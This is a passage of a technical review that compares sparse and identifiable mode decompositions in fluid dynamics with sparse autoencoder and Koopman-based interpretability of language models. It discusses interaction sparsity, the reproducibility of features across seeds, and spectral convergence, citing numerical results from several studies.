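In turbulence, energy passes between modes in groups of three, and only some of these groups matter much. But with POD modes, nearly all the products usually have nonzero weights. Rubini, Lasagna and Da Ronch (2020), in *l1-based sparsification of energy interactions in unsteady lid-driven cavity flow*, remove the weak ones by regression. For each mode they minimise

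‖Θβ − ȧ‖² + γ‖β‖₁

where ȧ is the coefficient's measured rate of change, the columns of Θ hold a constant, all the coefficients and all their products, and β holds the weights. As in sparse coding, the second term sets many weights to exactly zero.

Rubini and colleagues test this on chaotic flow in a box with a sliding lid. The sparse models reproduce the main structures and stay stable over long runs, even though the regression doesn't require stability. They also compare POD modes with modes that each oscillate at one frequency. In both cases the remaining interactions agree with what physicists expect in two-dimensional turbulence, but their pattern and number differ considerably. How sparse the interactions look therefore depends partly on the basis.

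A basis can be chosen to make the interactions between its modes sparse. In *A-priori sparsification of Galerkin-based reduced order models*, Rubini, Lasagna and Da Ronch (2021) start with two or three times as many POD modes as they want to keep and combine them into a smaller orthogonal set. They choose the new modes to capture as much energy as possible while reducing the total size of the quadratic weights by a set factor.

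The remaining interactions matched established physics only when Rubini and colleagues required the model to be sparse and also to run stably with the right average energy. To run this way, the model needs modes that include some of the weak, small-scale motions that dissipate energy, which ranking modes by energy would leave out.

Jacobian SAEs are the closest equivalent for language models, since they also choose a basis in which interactions are sparse. But their loss doesn't require a model built from the features to work on its own. Weight decomposition comes closer to requiring this, because training repeatedly runs a model built from the parts and compares its output with the original model's.

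Fluid dynamicists also know the form of their equations in advance. Interpretability researchers have to discover which kinds of interaction to include, because the nonlinearity in a feed-forward block has no exact form as short as the one for attention scores, which are quadratic in the normalised states.

### Do the interactions have to be linear?

Under the invariance residual, every nonlinear interaction counts as a failure. By that standard, POD modes would also fail whenever the products in a Galerkin model matter, yet fluid dynamicists don't consider the modes wrong for that reason.

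Suppose features A and B are each active half of the time, independently, and the next layer switches on a feature C when both are active. All three have the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction of C is

A/2 + B/2 − 1/4

which is wrong by 1/4 in every case. The root mean square of C is 1/2, so the residual is 0.5, about the same as for the SAE features in Gemma and Qwen3. But A, B and C describe this step perfectly, and adding the product AB makes the prediction exact. A high residual can therefore mean that the features are right and the linear map is too simple.

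This defence works only if we limit how complicated the interactions may be. Given attention's output, the 768 numbers in GPT-2's residual stream determine the next state exactly. So if we allow any nonlinear function, every set of features that preserves the whole activation will pass, including the raw coordinates that researchers wanted to replace.

There is some evidence that the interactions are fairly simple. Farnik and colleagues find that a feed-forward block is approximately linear when expressed in their learned features. This is compatible with Dhor and Chen's high residuals, because a Jacobian covers only the features active at one token, while the residual comes from a single map for all tokens.

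Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model's weights into subcomponents and estimated how strongly these affect each other at the neurons of each feed-forward block. In the first layer, most of these effects are much smaller than a subcomponent's effect on itself. Many of the large effects occur within groups that work together or involve a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. But the second layer has many more interactions, and the researchers call their measure crude, partly because it doesn't account for whether an interaction changes the model's output.

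A fairer test of SAE features would let each next-layer feature depend on products of features in the current layer, as in the sparse flow models, and count the products needed to predict that feature accurately on new text. A dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, but if 32 features are active at a token, only 496 of the pairwise products are nonzero there.

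## Would a second analysis find the same features?

Counting interactions between features is of little use if a second dictionary fitted to the same activations contains different features. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the results.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this idea to SAEs. Its definition of identifiability requires two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data to end up with nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The paper treats this as a minimum requirement, because two different dictionaries can't both be the true one. But a method can meet it and still find the wrong features, as PCA does when it returns the same two mixtures of the concepts 60 degrees apart every time.

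### What each method determines

POD modes are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. If the eigenvalues are all different, each mode is unique except for its sign. If two are equal, the data determine only the plane that the two modes span. For the travelling sine wave, sin(ξ) and cos(ξ) have equal variance, so shifting both by the same phase gives an equally valid pair of modes.

Near-ties cause trouble too. With M independent Gaussian snapshots, sampling error typically rotates two modes with variances λ₁ and λ₂ within their plane by about

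√(λ₁λ₂/M) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

radians. For 1,000 snapshots, this is about 1 degree if the variances are 4 and 1, but 19 degrees if they are 1.1 and 1.

DMD eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates T. The map A becomes TAT⁻¹, and if Av = λv, then

(TAT⁻¹)(Tv) = λ(Tv)

In the two-variable system, changing the units of x₂ changes the angle between the eigenvectors but leaves the eigenvalues at 0.9 and 0.5. The eigenvalues are guaranteed to stay the same only if the new coordinates are linear combinations of the old ones. Adding a new function to the list, such as x² in the earlier closed example, can add or change eigenvalues.

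Sparse dictionaries need stronger conditions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical one based on the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes with at most m active atoms. The three vectors in a plane have a spark of 3, so codes with one active atom are unique, but codes with two are not because u₁ + u₂ = −u₃.

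That condition concerns the codes for a known dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem under which the dictionary is unique too. The theorem requires that every activation be an exact sum of at most k atoms and that the data cover enough combinations of atoms. For n atoms, it uses k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms. That comes to 940,800 examples for 16 atoms with three active, but more than 10³⁶⁰ for 16,384 atoms with 64 active.

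Far fewer examples may be enough in practice. In a test with 16 atoms and 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.97 with the true dictionary. But the theorem assumes an exact sum, and SAEs on language models always leave some error. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the unique answer.

### How fluid dynamicists check convergence

Running POD twice on the same snapshots gives the same modes, so fluid dynamicists mainly check whether different snapshots would give different modes. One way to check is to add snapshots until the results stop changing much. In *Towards a Simplified Dynamic Wake Model using POD Analysis* (2014), the first two eigenvalues change by less than 5% after about 11,000 snapshots. The basic shape of the fourth mode is visible after 1,000 snapshots and hardly changes after 6,000, but higher modes converge less well.

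Another way to test this is to split the recording. *Nozzle dynamics and wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2020) computes SPOD modes from a full recording and from each half, then takes the inner product of corresponding modes. The inner product is above 0.8 for the leading modes. Under one of two weightings, it falls to 0.6–0.7 for the next modes and lower for later ones.

This test is lenient because each half is part of the full recording. Suppose the full-record mode is the average of the two half-record modes, rescaled to unit length. If the half-record modes have an inner product of ρ, each scores √((1 + ρ)/2) against the full-record mode. Orthogonal half-record modes would therefore each score 0.71, and a score of 0.8 would correspond to an inner product of only 0.28 between them. The calculation is rough, but comparing the half-record modes directly would clearly be stricter.

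Few modes pass even lenient tests. *SPOD and resolvent analysis of near-wall coherent structures in turbulent pipe flows* (2020) uses two subsets, each with 75% of the data, and counts only the first two or three modes as converged. *Wavepackets in subsonic elliptical jets* (2026) finds a similar limit with 151,356 snapshots. The test checks each mode separately, so researchers can still interpret the leading ones.

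### Do SAEs with different seeds agree?

SAE training also starts from random weights, and its loss has many local minima, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

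Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced it.

Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. Although this figure is higher, it can't be compared directly with a share of matched features. The average would also be 0.80 if 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

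Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The result depends on the design:

| SAE design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
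|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the opposite in their 16-atom test, where standard SAEs reached a similarity of only 0.63 with the true dictionary. Results from small artificial examples may therefore not carry over to language models.

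More training does not remove the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M with three seeds. With 64 active features, 64% of features reappeared in both other runs. The share was 56% with 128 active features and only 3% with 256. This drop may be related to the spark condition. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so any 513 atoms are linearly dependent, and no dictionary can guarantee unique codes with more than 256 active atoms. Many features were also nearly inactive in the 256-feature runs, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

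Lim and colleagues can predict from a single run which features will reappear in another. The best single predictor is how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours are more likely to reappear, although the researchers expected the opposite.

### Attempts to improve agreement

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. However, the method requires training several SAEs first.

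Nelson and colleagues change the SAE itself. Their first change lets coefficients be negative, so the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. The second penalises overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together, and the third gives the encoder several steps to find a code. On artificial data, the three changes together made the dictionaries and codes almost identical across seeds. On Pythia-160M, with 40 active features per token, the results were different:

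| Design | Similarity of dictionaries | Active features in common, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | about 23 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.87 | about 31 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.86 | about 28 |
| Several encoder steps added | 0.80 | about 22 |

The right-hand column converts their overlap score into a number of features. The full method had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining problem is in the optimisation.

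The table also shows that comparing dictionaries isn't enough, because two TopK SAEs can have fairly similar atoms and still use quite different ones to describe the same token. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even with identical dictionaries, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct equally well using other atoms.

### Is disagreement harmless?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Some disagreement between analyses is harmless. For example, two analyses can choose different phases for the travelling wave's two modes, but each pair of modes spans the same plane.

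Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much SAE disagreement is of this kind. They built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces. This is weaker evidence, because the effective dimension of these subspaces is roughly 60% that of the whole space, and subspaces this large overlap a lot anyway.

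Their ablation results are more convincing. Removing even a large number of unstable features hardly changes the reconstruction or the model's prediction loss. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

Song and colleagues object that if features change between runs, researchers have to label them again each time, and others can't easily replicate circuits built from them. Whether this matters depends on the use. A feature that detects fraud reliably on new text is useful even if no other SAE contains it. But finding no feature for deception means little if another seed might have produced one. Small average effects don't show that the changes are harmless, since they can hide a feature that matters only in rare situations.

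### Does the Koopman spectrum converge?

Dhor and Chen look for reproducibility in the eigenvalues of the linear map between layers. They prove that if the list of N functions is closed and some regularity conditions hold, the eigenvalue error is, with high probability, at most about

Cκ√(N/M)

Here M is the number of samples, κ measures non-normality, and C doesn't depend on M. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

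Nobody knows the true eigenvalues of a language model's Koopman operator, so Dhor and Chen use a split-record test. They fit the map separately to two sets of documents, pair the eigenvalues from the two fits and record the largest difference. An exponent of −0.5 means that this difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. They measured exponents of −0.506 on Qwen3-8B-Base, −0.329 on Gemma-2-2B and −0.286 on GPT-2 small. At the GPT-2 rate, halving the difference takes about 11 times as much data, compared with four times at −0.5.

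The Qwen3 result applies only to the largest difference. For the median difference the exponent is −0.338, so most of the spectrum doesn't reach the predicted rate. Dhor and Chen rule out heavy-tailed data and correlations within documents as explanations for the slow convergence on GPT-2. They think their samples of about 400,000 are still too small, since the theorem's threshold for GPT-2's eigenvalues is about 10 million.

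Convergence is also weak evidence that the functions are well chosen. On GPT-2, random directions gave an exponent of −0.290, almost the same as the main dictionary's. If the list of functions isn't closed, both halves can converge to the same wrong eigenvalues.

Modes are harder to reproduce than eigenvalues. If a symmetric map has eigenvalues 0.900 and 0.903, and estimation error adds 0.003 to both off-diagonal entries, the eigenvalues move by only about 0.002 but the eigenvectors rotate by 32 degrees. The smallest gaps between eigenvalues in the fitted maps are also about 0.003. Dhor and Chen estimate that guaranteeing GPT-2's eigenvectors would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples.

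In their indirect-object naming task, they chose the 16 modes that contributed most to the correct answer and repeated the choice on independent samples. The subspaces spanned by the chosen modes had a median agreement of only 0.290, where 1 would be perfect. An analyst could therefore reproduce the list of eigenvalues but not the set of modes responsible for the behaviour.

### Comparing two models

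Dhor and Chen's theory predicts that two models with the same spectrum would respond in the same way to small interventions. To test for shared structure, they propose treating two models as distinct if their spectra differ more than the spectra from two halves of one model's data differ from each other.

The test classified every pair as distinct, including all nine pairs of Pythia-160M copies that differed only in their random seed. The smallest distance among these nine was 4.64 times the threshold. Dhor and Chen explain that the threshold covers only sampling error, but each model also has its own list of functions, which causes differences that more data can't remove. The copies may also have different true spectra, since training from different seeds needn't produce the same map.

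The distances still contain some information. Halfway through the models, Pythia models trained from different seeds differ by a median of 3.9 times the threshold on an averaged measure, compared with 9.2 times for models from different families. Dhor and Chen suggest using the distance between seeds as the baseline. Only one architecture was trained from several seeds, so it is too early to know how well that would work.

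### Training an SAE for closure

Dhor and Chen argue that SAEs disagree because their training objective doesn't require closure, so tuning can't fix the problem. To test this, they add a penalty to the SAE loss:

γ‖z′ − Az − Bu‖²

Here z is the current code, z′ is the code at the next layer and u is attention's output. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with 3,072 features, 32 of them active per token, and three seeds per setting:

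| Measure | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral distance between data halves | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Features still in use | 77% | 58% |
| Similarity of features between seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The penalty cut the spectral distance by 41%, but reconstruction worsened and the features agreed less between seeds. If a list of functions is closed, any invertible mixture of them is closed too, so closure does not favor one of these sets of features over another and should not be expected to improve agreement.

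Agreement may have dropped simply because more features fell out of use. If unused features keep nearly random directions, the best match for each among 3,072 others in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.13. If the features in use have an average similarity of 0.65 at both settings, the overall average would be 0.53 with 77% in use and 0.43 with 58%, which almost exactly matches the measurements. Dhor and Chen would need to report agreement for only the features in use to show that the penalty itself makes those features less reproducible.

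### Are identifiable features unreadable?

Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". They base this on the theorem that principal directions and Koopman modes differ when the map is non-normal, and on the naming task, where removing principal directions had the larger effect.

This evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion. Principal directions are also identifiable, up to sign, when their variances are well separated, so the theorem compares two identifiable sets of directions. The naming task measures influence on the output, and nobody tested whether people could understand either set.

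SAE features could still be identifiable without closure. Closure is a sufficient condition for Dhor and Chen's theorem, but the theorems on sparse dictionaries use other conditions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) assume that every activation is an exact sparse sum of "atomic" features and that the data contain rich enough combinations of them. They prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. They also prove that larger SAEs should recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common, if the number of active features is set appropriately.

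Peng and colleagues test this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For PCA, the overlap was at most 15% and mostly 0%, so PCA is perfectly reproducible on one dataset but much less so when the texts change.

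These results challenge the claim that SAEs inevitably find different features, but matching features don't prove that the assumed atomic features exist. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the theory in this area assumes that a particular process generated the data.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a general conflict between identifiable and readable features. Their stable features had better automatic descriptions than their unstable ones, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. Stable features more often responded to phrases or broader meanings, and unstable ones to fragments of words. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get good descriptions, but few were stable. A set of features would be a decisive counterexample to Dhor and Chen's claim if it reappeared across seeds, had descriptions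 that were accurate on new text, and predicted its own values at the next layer.
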